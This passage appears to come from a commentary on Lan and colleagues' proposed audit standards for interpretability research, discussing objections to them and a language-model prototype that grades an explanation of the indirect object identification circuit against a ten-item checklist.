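They take this objection seriously. They write that a study that passes an audit isn't automatically robust, that the guidelines should be only one part of an assessment, and that nobody should trust the system until people have tested it in practice. They also reject the argument that a method that works needs no audit, because someone still has to define "works" and test the method under realistic conditions.

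Lan and colleagues defend setting standards now against the possible objection that it is too early in such a fast-moving field. They argue that starting now would reveal disagreements sooner, and that general techniques such as activation patching will last even if particular methods don't. This seems right for broad advice, such as comparing a method with a simple baseline, but it is less convincing for detailed recipes, which can quickly fall out of use, as ghost grads did.

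Their own prototype shows how false assurance could arise. They gave a language model a checklist of ten items and a short explanation of the indirect object identification circuit. The model passed the explanation on eight items and failed it on two: repeating the analysis from different random starting points, and exploring ties when deciding which components to remove. Both criticisms are useful, but the prototype checks only whether the text provides evidence for each item, so an explanation that confidently described a faulty experiment could still pass.
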